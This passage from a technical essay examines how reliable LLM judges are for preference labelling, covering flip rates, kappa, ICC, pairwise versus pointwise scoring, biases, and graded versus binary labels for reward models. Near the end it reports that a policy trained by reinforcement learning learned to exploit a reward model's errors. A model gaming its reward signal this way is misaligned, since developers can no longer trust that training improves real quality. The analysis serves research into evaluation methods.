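The results for emotions are similar, as the title of *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) suggests. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a correlation of only about 0.1 between disagreement among models and disagreement among people, though their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

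Some results are more encouraging. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) grouped questions by whether three human annotators agreed fully, split two to one or all differed, and found that models were less certain when the annotators agreed less. But the models expressed uncertainty too often, choosing "Unknown/Hard to Say" in many cases where an individual annotator took a side.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the spread of judges' score distributions with the spread of human labels. On 961 pairs from MT-Bench, they found a weak correlation in every setting but one. Even scores given to each response separately partly predicted whether people would disagree when comparing the two. On HelpSteer2, they found a weak correlation for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and none for complexity or verbosity.

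The positive and negative findings are fairly consistent, since judges can partly tell which items people will dispute but predict poorly how many people will take each side. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation. That might be enough to choose which pairs to send to human annotators first, but it doesn't justify reading a judge's 0.70 as meaning that 70% of people would take that side.

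### Whose opinions should count

Even a perfect prediction of people's judgments has to specify which people. Liu, Pan and colleagues have in mind everyone who uses the language, but the people who provide labels are a much narrower group. The 33 annotators in the comparison by Dsouza and Kovatchev came from one graduate computer science course, and the readability ratings that He and colleagues reanalysed came from nine computer science students. Students may be reasonable judges of readable code, but there is less reason to think they represent the people who receive wedding messages.

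A single share can also hide disagreement between groups. If 90% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size prefer the brief message, the overall share is 50%, which describes neither group. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises a related worry about using AI judges for contested tasks such as detecting hate speech. AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing people with them can remove disagreement that matters.

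The right population depends on the decision. For the interest pair, votes are irrelevant because the answer can be calculated. For toxicity, a developer might want to block a comment that even a minority reasonably find toxic, so a 30% share could be enough to block it. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the person who will use the ratings should make this choice, rather than the raters or the judge making it implicitly through forced answers.

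For the wedding message, the opinions of the user and the friend who will read it matter most. A poll of the public is a fallback for when the policy has no information about either of them, and it can't show which half of the public this user belongs to. The policy could reply with a question, such as "Would you like something short or something warmer?" But if the judge marks clarifying questions down, as the one Zhang and colleagues tested did, the policy will learn to guess.

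## How reliable judges are on forced choices and on finer scales

A fully reliable judge would repeat its verdict on a second run, keep it when the prompt or the scale changed, and agree with other judges and with people. Many judges meet only some of these criteria. For example, a judge that always picks the first message it reads repeats its verdicts perfectly as long as the order stays fixed. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this fault in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At temperature 0, both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, but both also had strong position bias.

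### Flip rate, kappa and ICC

The flip rate measures how inconsistent a judge is: it is the share of the judge's verdicts on one pair that differ from its most common verdict. If a judge compares the two wedding messages 50 times, picks A 35 times, picks B 12 times and calls 3 ties, its flip rate is 15/50, or 30%. Random choices between A and B would give a flip rate near 50%. With ties as a third outcome, the maximum is 67%.

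Two single runs disagree at a higher rate than the flip rate. In this example, they match with probability $0.70^2+0.24^2+0.06^2 \approx 0.55$, so they disagree about 45% of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Let $p_o$ be the share of items on which they actually agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Then

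$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, for example, two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions (76%). But one judge favoured response A on 72% of the questions and the other on 59%, so they would have agreed about 51% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is therefore $(0.76-0.51)/(1-0.51) \approx 0.51$.

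For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). Scores vary because the responses differ in quality, because some raters are more generous than others, and because of noise. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the responses. Writing $V$ for variance and averaging over $k$ raters,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{responses}}}{V_{\text{responses}}+(V_{\text{raters}}+V_{\text{noise}})/k}.$$

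If differences between the responses account for half the variance in a single rater's scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.50 for one rater and 0.86 for the average of six.

The ICC also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If a rater's errors always have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.80 on responses whose quality has a variance of 4, but only 0.20 on responses whose quality has a variance of 0.25. Any judge will therefore look less reliable on responses of similar quality, and a policy tends to produce such responses when it answers the same prompt twice.

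### Fifty verdicts on each pair

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested how consistently two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, answered when they repeated the same comparison. It used 29 closely matched pairs, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini (average score 9.3 out of 10) and one from GPT-4o (average 9.4). The judges compared every pair 50 times at temperature 1, answering "A", "B" or "tie".

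The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but rates varied widely between questions. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions (28%) and never changed its verdict on another 8 to 10. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and the highest rate was 56%. Verdicts were stable on knowledge and roleplay questions, and most of the flips were in coding, writing and reasoning.

The results for individual questions imply that two single runs would disagree about 18% of the time. The paper's estimate that one verdict in seven would change on a second run is too low because it uses the 13.6% flip rate, which compares each verdict with the majority verdict.

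Taking a majority vote makes the verdict more reliable. One verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and on average it took 3 votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. Stable questions hardly need the extra votes, though, while unstable ones need far more than 11. If a judge picks A 56% of the time, a majority of 11 votes favors A only 66% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 185 votes. It isn't worth making 185 calls to get the label "A", because a soft label of 0.56 describes the judge's preference better.

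The flip rate in this study mixes random variation with order effects, because the software shuffled the two responses from trial to trial. A judge that always picked the first response would flip on half the trials even if its judgments involved no randomness. A rerun at temperature 0, with 10 trials per question, partly separates the two causes. Flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If order had caused most of the flips, most should have remained, assuming that the shuffling continued, so most of the variation probably came from sampling.

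The paper attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers run the model, but the order of the answers would explain them equally well. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, as one would expect from a judge that chooses by position. Measuring the flip rate separately for each order would show which explanation is right.

Temperature 0 makes labels more repeatable, but it also removes any trace of how close each decision was.

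Both judges were also given a second prompt on 10 of the questions, for 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The paper calls the two prompts equivalent, but the second also told the judge to think step by step. Some of these majorities would have changed by chance anyway, since a few questions were almost evenly split under the first prompt.

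Disagreement between the two judges was a separate problem that more votes could not fix. On one hard question, GPT-4o-mini picked A in all 50 trials, while GPT-4.1-mini picked B in 45 of 50. Both judges gave highly repeatable answers, but if the question had a right answer, at least one judge was wrong.

How often judges agree also depends on whether ties are included. *MindTailor* (2026) had three inexpensive judges compare replies to people seeking emotional support. Any two judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time when a tie counted as a verdict, and 82% to 91% of the time on comparisons that neither judge called a tie. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether the replies differed enough to pick a winner.

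### Stronger judges

The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were small and are now old. Norman and colleagues tested much stronger judges, but at temperature 0, so their results give no flip rate to compare with the 13.6%. Their main evidence is the judges' agreement with reference labels, which mark the response humans preferred on MT-Bench and the objectively correct response on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
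|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 |

Stronger judges are far better at identifying correct answers, but they match human preferences only slightly better than GPT-4o did in 2024. One likely reason is that people legitimately disagree about many MT-Bench pairs, which limits how well any single verdict can match their preferences. A developer who chose a judge by MT-Bench alone would rate Llama 3.3 70B above GPT-5.4 and get a much worse judge of maths and code.

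On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. Kappa's correction for chance explains part of the gap, since 84.9% agreement on evenly balanced two-way choices would give a kappa of about 0.70. The rest probably comes from pairs that people called ties, which the agreement figure leaves out and kappa seems to include.

### Whether the range of the scale matters

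*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. Twelve graduate students and six AI judges scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on each scale. The AI judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models.

The researchers averaged the students' scores for each item, averaged the judges' scores, and computed the ICC between the two averages.

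| Scale | ICC between people and judges | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, by a small margin. Li and colleagues reran Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash at three lower temperatures, and across all four temperatures 0–5 came first or tied for first in six of eight comparisons. But the reruns used the same human scores, so they don't show whether scores from other people would rank the scales in the same order. If scales with fewer points were generally better, we would also expect 0–100 to do worst, and it didn't.

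On MT-Bench, whose open-ended answers are the most similar to ordinary preference data, the judges' scores agreed best with people's scores on the 0–10 scale. The ICC was 0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100. With only 25 items, each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.15, so the order could well be due to chance.

A more robust result is that the judges agreed with one another much less on MT-Bench than people did. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the judges' average score was 0.632, compared with 0.899 for people. The comparison slightly favours people, because averaging twelve people removes more noise than averaging six judges. The ICC formula implies that six people would have reached about 0.82, still much higher than 0.632.

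Agreement between people and judges was low on MT-Bench, even though their scores differed by an average of only 8.5% of the scale. The difference was larger, at 10.2%, on a benchmark of sentence similarity where the ICC was 0.905. Sentence pairs range from unrelated to identical in meaning, so small errors hardly affect their order. Errors of the same size can easily reverse the order of two answers when most answers are fairly good.

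Each judge was also inconsistent across scales. After the researchers converted all scores to a common range, the average ICC between a judge's scores on the three scales was above 0.9 for sentence similarity and 0.74 for MT-Bench. For Mistral 7B on MT-Bench, it was only 0.48. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of this inconsistency would have appeared even on a single scale.

The study provides little evidence about how many steps a scale should have, because it varied the range of the numbers but didn't fix the number of steps. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale; someone using 0–5 could answer 3.7, for example. The study also had no binary condition, so it can't show whether scores on any of these scales are more reliable than a binary choice.

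A judge given a finer scale may use only some of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 different values. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed scores from a much smaller judge, GPT-4.1-nano, and found that 61% were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Clear winners with nearly equal scores

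In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the two judges also scored each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two responses was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet when they compared the responses directly, they usually named a winner, though a tie was allowed. A tie was never the most common verdict for GPT-4o-mini, and was the most common for GPT-4.1-mini on only three questions. The paper concludes that pairwise judging amplifies differences that don't exist.

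Another explanation is that the differences exist but the scores are too coarse to show them. When both responses deserve about 9.3 out of 10, there is little room left to separate them. The paper's statistical test doesn't rule this out, because it measures whether the A responses scored higher than the B responses across all the questions. They may not have, even if A is clearly better on half of the questions and B on the other half.

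Repeated scores seem to contain more information than the paper suggests. A judge's scores for one response had a standard deviation of about 0.60. Averaging 50 scores per response leaves an uncertainty of about 0.12 on the gap between two responses, so a gap of 0.36 on a single question would be three times the uncertainty. Single scores are much less useful because they leave an uncertainty of about 0.85 on the gap. The intraclass correlation of single scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

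Testing whether a judge chooses well between equally scored responses requires comparing its choices with an outside standard of quality.

### The case for comparing

Landesberg made this comparison in a study of best-of-n selection, in which a judge scores several responses to one prompt and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. The chosen response in a best-against-worst preference pair is selected the same way. The main dataset had 5,000 prompts with four serious responses each, all from Llama models. Every response had a reference score, which Landesberg describes as a proxy for true quality.

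Across all responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in about 67% of pairs. It identified the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

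Landesberg also reports recovery, the improvement over a random pick as a share of the improvement from always picking the best response. Picking responses by GPT-5's scores gave a recovery of 21.0%.

GPT-5 then compared 7,000 pairs of these responses directly, with a tie allowed.

| Method | Ties | Agreement with the reference when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
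| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score although one was better according to the reference. When it compared the responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of those cases and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore often tell apart responses that it had scored equally, which counts against the idea that judges mostly invent differences in pairwise comparisons.

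A comparison can also yield a confidence level, not just a choice of A or B. Landesberg tested several ways of getting one and measured their calibration error, the average distance between the stated probability and how often the judge was right. Asking the judge for the probability that A was better gave an error of 0.12, while reading the probabilities of the answer tokens gave 0.27.

A study of legal work also favours comparisons, for both people and AI judges. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks, told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one lawyers then compared answers in pairs for some tasks and scored each answer with a rubric for others. A rubric is a list of specific criteria that add or subtract points.

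The lawyers preferred the answer that was meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. When they used rubrics, that answer got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics. GPT-5.4 scored 59.9% with comparisons and 42.7% with rubrics, and all eight AI judges in the study did better with comparisons.

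However, the answer intended as the better one was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons, replacing the weaker answer in each pair with a new version longer than the excellent one. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3%.

To estimate how much of the original preference was due to length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

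$$50+Q+L=70.3, \qquad 50+Q-L=43.7.$$

This gives $L=13.3$ and $Q=7.0$, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With length balanced, the lawyers would pick the excellent answer 57.0% of the time. This is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different samples and length may have raised the rubric figure too. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more.

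The rubrics were an atypical form of pointwise judging, and a judge that simply rates overall quality from 1 to 10 might do better. In about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, the two answers got the same number of points. For GPT-5.4, the deductions cancelled out the extra points that better answers earned, and removing the deductions substantially improved the ordering.

### The case for scoring

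Comparisons also make judges more sensitive to differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open judges, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They recorded which response each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content.

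The rewritten response won 35% of the time when the judges compared the two responses directly, but only 9% when they scored each one alone. The judges' original preferences may have been wrong, but a change of tone was not a good reason to reverse them.

A second experiment used pairs designed to be equal. Both responses followed every formatting instruction in the prompt, as a program could check, and they differed only in style. When the judges scored each response separately, the scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs. In direct comparisons, the judges called a tie on only 2% to 7%, although their prompt offered that option.

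Low sensitivity alone could explain these results, because a judge that gave every response a 6 would never be swayed by an assertive tone. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by making one response break one, two or three formatting instructions and sound more assertive. Separate scores still identified the better response about as accurately as before, but direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the response broke only one or two instructions. So the judge could detect faults when scoring responses separately, at least when the faults were specific and the prompt told it to look for them. Coarse scores may miss more when the standard is vaguer, as it is for helpfulness.

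The same pattern appears with judges of recorded speech. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, played judges two copies of a recording that differed only in volume. All five judges that made comparisons favoured the louder copy, by 58% to 42% on average. Scores given to each copy separately mostly showed no clear preference. People also favoured the louder copy 61% of the time, so the judges' comparisons reflected a difference that listeners notice, though volume has nothing to do with the quality of the speech.

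A judge's comparisons can also be inconsistent with one another. It may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no best response. Tripathi and colleagues found such inconsistent triples in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Cycles can't occur when the judge gives each response a single score.

This may partly explain why comparisons did worse in another of Landesberg's tests, where the judge had to find the best of four responses by comparing all six pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for comparisons and 26.2% for scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's scores did far better here than in the main dataset, so the exact figures probably won't carry over. But a developer who draws four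 or more responses per prompt can't assume that the advantage comparisons have with two responses extends to larger groups.

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Small differences in quality or tone influence a judge's verdict more when it sees two responses side by side. This helped in Landesberg's study, where the pairs differed in quality in ways the scores had missed. Tripathi and colleagues added differences in tone that were unrelated to quality, and there comparisons made the judgements worse. For preference training, the effect of comparisons depends on which kind of difference dominates when one policy answers the same prompt twice.

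### Pairs as close as two samples from one model

Most of this evidence comes from pairs that differ more systematically than two ordinary samples do. The pairs in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were similar in quality but came from two models. In *JudgmentBench*, one model wrote all the answers under different instructions, and the excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. The restyled responses and the louder recordings were almost identical to the originals apart from one deliberate change.

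Two small results concern repeated samples more directly, and the scores were nearly useless in both. Sood argues that judges are better at ordering responses than at measuring them. The main evidence is that the higher-scored response was the better one 73.6% of the time, excluding ties. But most of those comparisons were between responses to different prompts, which doesn't help in building preference pairs.

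Sood also had 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The scores ordered 22 of the 26 untied pairs correctly (84.6%). However, 18 of those 26 included a deliberately unhelpful response, and the scores were right on four of the other eight. Fourteen of the 49 pairs compared a response with one from a "clone", apparently the same model sampled again. The scores tied on 12 of these and were wrong on the other two. The judge was the very small GPT-4.1-nano, and the reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than from people.

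Landesberg's pilot study matches the usual way of making on-policy pairs. Llama 3.3 70B answered each of 24 prompts four times, GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses as the judge, and GPT-5.2 provided the reference scores. The judge's scores tied on 69.4% of pairs. The judge picked the best response 27.4% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Recovery was 2.2%.

A stronger judge would probably do better. On 500 prompts from Landesberg's main dataset, recovery from scores ranged from 18.6% with Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% with GPT-5.2. Averaging several scores for each response also helps to break ties. In another sample of 500 prompts, the top score was tied 99% of the time after one round of scoring and 29% of the time after averaging five. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the newly broken ties were resolved little better than by guessing.

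Neither small study tried direct comparison on its repeated samples. The nearest evidence is GPT-5's accuracy on the tied pairs in Landesberg's main dataset, which ranged from 94.1% when the reference scores were far apart to 66.3% when they were close. If two samples from one policy are like the close pairs, about a third of the binary labels would be wrong. Abas and colleagues found that flipping 20% of labels at random lowered a model's score on school maths by 11 points. Mistakes between two nearly equal responses should do less damage than random flips, provided the mistakes don't all favour the same style.

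## Whether a finer label teaches more than a binary one

A finer label lets a judge record that two responses are nearly equal instead of having to pick a winner. Liu, Pan and colleagues, who proposed telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response, also proved that finer labels have a statistical advantage over binary ones. The proof is correct, but one of its premises fails for many AI judges, and it assumes binary labels that are noisier than the ones judges usually give.

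### The argument for finer labels

Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer response A to response B. Let $Z$ be the label, which can take certain values between 0 and 1, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. The first premise is that labels are unbiased, meaning that for every pair their average equals the true share:

$$E[Z] = p.$$

Individual labels can be far off and still give an accurate average if their errors cancel. Liu, Pan and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

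Binary labels meet this premise if annotators are a random sample of the population and report their own preferences. When 80% of people prefer A, the label is 1 with probability 0.8, so it averages 0.8, the true share. Finer labels also require annotators to use the steps in the right proportions. If everyone calls a corrected typo "slightly better", the finer labels average 0.75, while binary labels would average 1, which is the true share.

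The second premise is that the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. The label only multiplies the two logarithms, so averaging the loss over many labels gives the same result as computing it once with the average label. At a reward gap of 1, for example, the loss is 0.31 for a label of 1 and 1.31 for a label of 0. If 80% of the labels are 1, the average loss is $0.8 \times 0.31 + 0.2 \times 1.31 = 0.51$, and a single label of 0.8 also gives 0.51. With unlimited data, all unbiased labels would therefore lead to the same reward model, so finer labels can help only because data is limited.

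The third premise is that a finer label is an average of coarser ones. We can make a three-level label binary by tossing a fair coin whenever it is 0.5. The binary label has the same average as the three-level one, so it is also unbiased. A binary label therefore behaves like a three-level label with coin-toss noise added.

From these premises, Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that, for the same number of pairs, finer labels give a Rademacher complexity no higher than binary labels do. The complexity is lowest when the label is the true probability. The result also covers DPO, whose loss has the same form.

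Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Imagine tossing a fair coin for each labelled pair, then searching all the reward models that training could produce for the one whose total loss on the "heads" pairs most exceeds its total loss on the "tails" pairs. The complexity is this difference divided by the number of pairs, averaged over many rounds of tosses. Because the coins have nothing to do with the responses, a class with high complexity can also fit accidents in its training labels. By a standard result, with high probability, the loss on new pairs exceeds the training loss by at most twice the complexity, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

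The best result of such a search is the maximum of many functions that are each linear in the labels. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. Replacing the coin-toss labels with their average therefore can't increase the complexity.

The theorem shows only that the complexity is no higher with ordinal feedback than with binary feedback. The two complexities could be equal, and the theorem doesn't give the size of any difference. A tighter limit on overfitting also doesn't guarantee a better reward model. The heading of the formal result, "Ordinal feedback always better than binary", is therefore a stronger claim than the proof supports.

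### How much noise a finer label removes

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A binary label drawn at random is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. A label from the set 0, 0.5 and 1 can reach the same average by taking the value 0.5 with probability 0.4 and the value 1 with probability 0.6:

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.8.$$

Its variance is

$$0.4 \times (0.5-0.8)^2 + 0.6 \times (1-0.8)^2 = 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06.$$

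The middle step removes more than 60% of the noise. In general, a label that takes only the two available values on either side of $p$, $a$ below and $b$ above, has variance $(p-a)(b-p)$. With five evenly spaced values, the neighbours of 0.8 are 0.75 and 1, and the variance falls to 0.01.

These figures assume that annotators use the middle steps as often as possible. An annotator with a three-level scale who never chooses 0.5 also gives unbiased labels, but their variance is still 0.16. If half of the annotators behave this way, the variance is 0.11. Offering a tie therefore reduces the variance little when the judge hardly ever returns one, and most of the judges in the previous section hardly ever did when they compared two responses directly.

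### Sampled labels and thresholded labels

The binary labels in the theorem are sampled, so when $p$ is 0.8, one label in five favours B. Developers who use an AI judge normally record the likelier verdict instead, so if the judge gives A a probability of 0.8, the label is 1 every time. This thresholded label has no random noise, but it is biased, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The table shows the average squared distance of each kind of label from the true probability, assuming for now that the judge knows that probability.

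| True probability | Sampled binary | Thresholded binary | Three-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.2025 | 0.0225 |
| 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.1225 | 0.0525 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.0600 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |

On a single pair, the thresholded label is always closer to the truth than the sampled one. Above 0.75, it is also closer than the three-level label. But the three-level label is far better on close pairs, which are common when one policy generates both responses.

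But errors on single pairs matter less than how they average out over many pairs. Suppose 10,000 pairs look alike to the reward model, and each has a true probability of 0.55. The average of the sampled labels will almost certainly be between 0.53 and 0.57, and will get closer to 0.55 with more pairs. The average of the thresholded labels will be exactly 1, however many pairs there are, because the errors are all in the same direction. A probability of 0.55 corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.20, but training on the thresholded labels pushes the gap to grow without limit, as it would if everyone preferred A.

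Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed a closely related case, in which a developer collects $m$ labels for each item and keeps only the majority vote. They assumed labellers follow a logistic curve, as in Bradley-Terry. A model trained on the majority votes still learns the right order, but it is overconfident by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m}$, so going from 4 votes per item to 16 roughly doubles the overconfidence. It also learns the order more slowly. With 16 votes per item, training on every vote cuts the random error to about a quarter of its single-vote level, while training on the majority cuts it only to about half. Majority votes are more robust, however, when the real labellers follow a different curve from the assumed one.

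Thresholding can even reverse which reply the reward model scores higher, if the model can't tell different kinds of prompt apart. Suppose 60% of the wedding invitations are casual, and for those 55% of readers prefer a warm reply to a brief one. The other 40% are formal, and for those only 5% prefer the warm reply. Across all invitations, readers prefer the warm reply $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 35\%$ of the time, so the model should score the brief reply higher, and sampled labels would train it to do so. Thresholded labels favour the warm reply on every casual invitation, or 60% of all pairs, so they would train the model to score the warm reply higher.

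*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) provides an experimental check from image classification. It trained classifiers on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by many people, who chose one of ten categories. It then measured how well each classifier predicted the distribution of human labels, using a loss where lower is better.

| Label used in training | Loss | Accuracy |
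|---|---|---|
| Full distribution of votes | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| One sampled vote, redrawn on every pass through the data | 0.505 | 87.0% |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% |

Training on single sampled labels worked as well as training on the full distribution, as expected when the loss is linear in the label. But this held only when the researchers drew new labels for every pass. When they reused each draw for 5, 10 or 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669, because the classifier fit the random variation in that draw. Most preference datasets contain only one fixed draw per pair, although training usually makes just one or two passes over the data. Majority voting reduced accuracy only slightly but made the predicted probabilities much worse, which is consistent with the theory of Cheng and colleagues.

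### The experiment with simulated labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested their theorem on a public dataset of 77,016 preference pairs. A reward model with 27 billion parameters scored both responses in each pair, and the researchers converted the score gap into a probability, which they treated as the true preference probability. Without scaling, most of these probabilities were close to 1, so the researchers divided the score gaps by 20/3 before converting them. This moved the peak of the distribution to between 0.6 and 0.7, which they considered more typical of human preferences.

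They then produced four kinds of label from each probability: a sampled binary label, a three-level label, a five-level label (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1) and the probability itself. They trained two small reward models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times each on every kind of label. The in-distribution test used 1,024 held-out pairs from the same dataset, and the out-of-distribution test was RewardBench.

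| Label | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, held-out pairs | Gemma, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (sampled) | 76.7% | 82.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Three-level | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Five-level | 81.0% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Full probability | 81.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 94.0% |

On RewardBench, finer labels clearly helped, and most of the improvement came from adding a middle step. The variance formula predicts this pattern. At a probability of 0.65, the variance is 0.23 for a sampled binary label, 0.05 for a three-level label and 0.02 for a five-level one, so the middle step removes most of the noise. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the differences were half a point or less. With a hinge loss instead of cross-entropy, Llama's total gain on RewardBench shrank from about 5 points to 2.

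However, sampling the binary labels put them at a serious disadvantage. The researchers tuned the divisor so that about half of the three-level labels would be ties. A pair whose likelier response has probability $p$ becomes a tie with probability $2(1-p)$, so $p$ must have averaged about 0.75, and roughly a quarter of the binary labels must have favoured the response that the 27-billion-parameter model rated less likely to be better. Thresholding, which always picks the likelier response, would have avoided these reversals, but the experiment didn't include it. The gain over ordinary, thresholded binary labels could be much smaller than 5 points.

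The experiment also can't test the first premise. The simulated labels were unbiased by construction, because the researchers defined the large reward model's probability as the truth.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* provides some of the missing comparison by using real split votes to train reward models on either the share of annotators who preferred each response or the majority choice, which is a thresholded label. With Llama 3.2 3B, the majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench when the training data was MultiPref (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy when it was HelpSteer3 (77.7% against 79.4%). On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the vote shares scored 2.2 and 0.6 points higher. So the large, consistent advantage of graded labels in the simulated experiment mostly disappears when the binary labels are thresholded.

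The vote shares did give more accurate probabilities in three of these four comparisons. They also worked better when the MultiPref reward models guided reinforcement learning. The policy trained against the majority-label model soon learned to exploit that model's errors, and the quality of its responses fell, possibly because thresholded labels inflate the reward gaps. If every gap doubles and the penalty for drifting from the reference model stays the same, the penalty has half as much influence.

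### What tied pairs add

In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties, which had a label of 0.5.

| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, held-out loss | Gemma, held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
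| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The researchers conclude that including some ties improves learning. The evidence from RewardBench is weak, since scores differ only slightly and follow no pattern as the proportion of ties rises from 0% to 75%. On held-out pairs from the dataset used for training, accuracy rose by about 1 point for Llama and 2 points for Gemma at the best proportion.

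The effect on the loss is much larger. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. Without ties, both models did worse than that, even though each ordered more than 92% of the held-out pairs correctly, so they must have been very overconfident. This follows from how the researchers generated the three-level labels. When the true probability is above 0.5, the label is either 0.5 or 1, so the pairs left after removing the ties all agree with the large reward model. Those pairs in effect have thresholded labels, which don't limit the reward gap. Ties do limit it, because they pull the gap towards 0 on close pairs.

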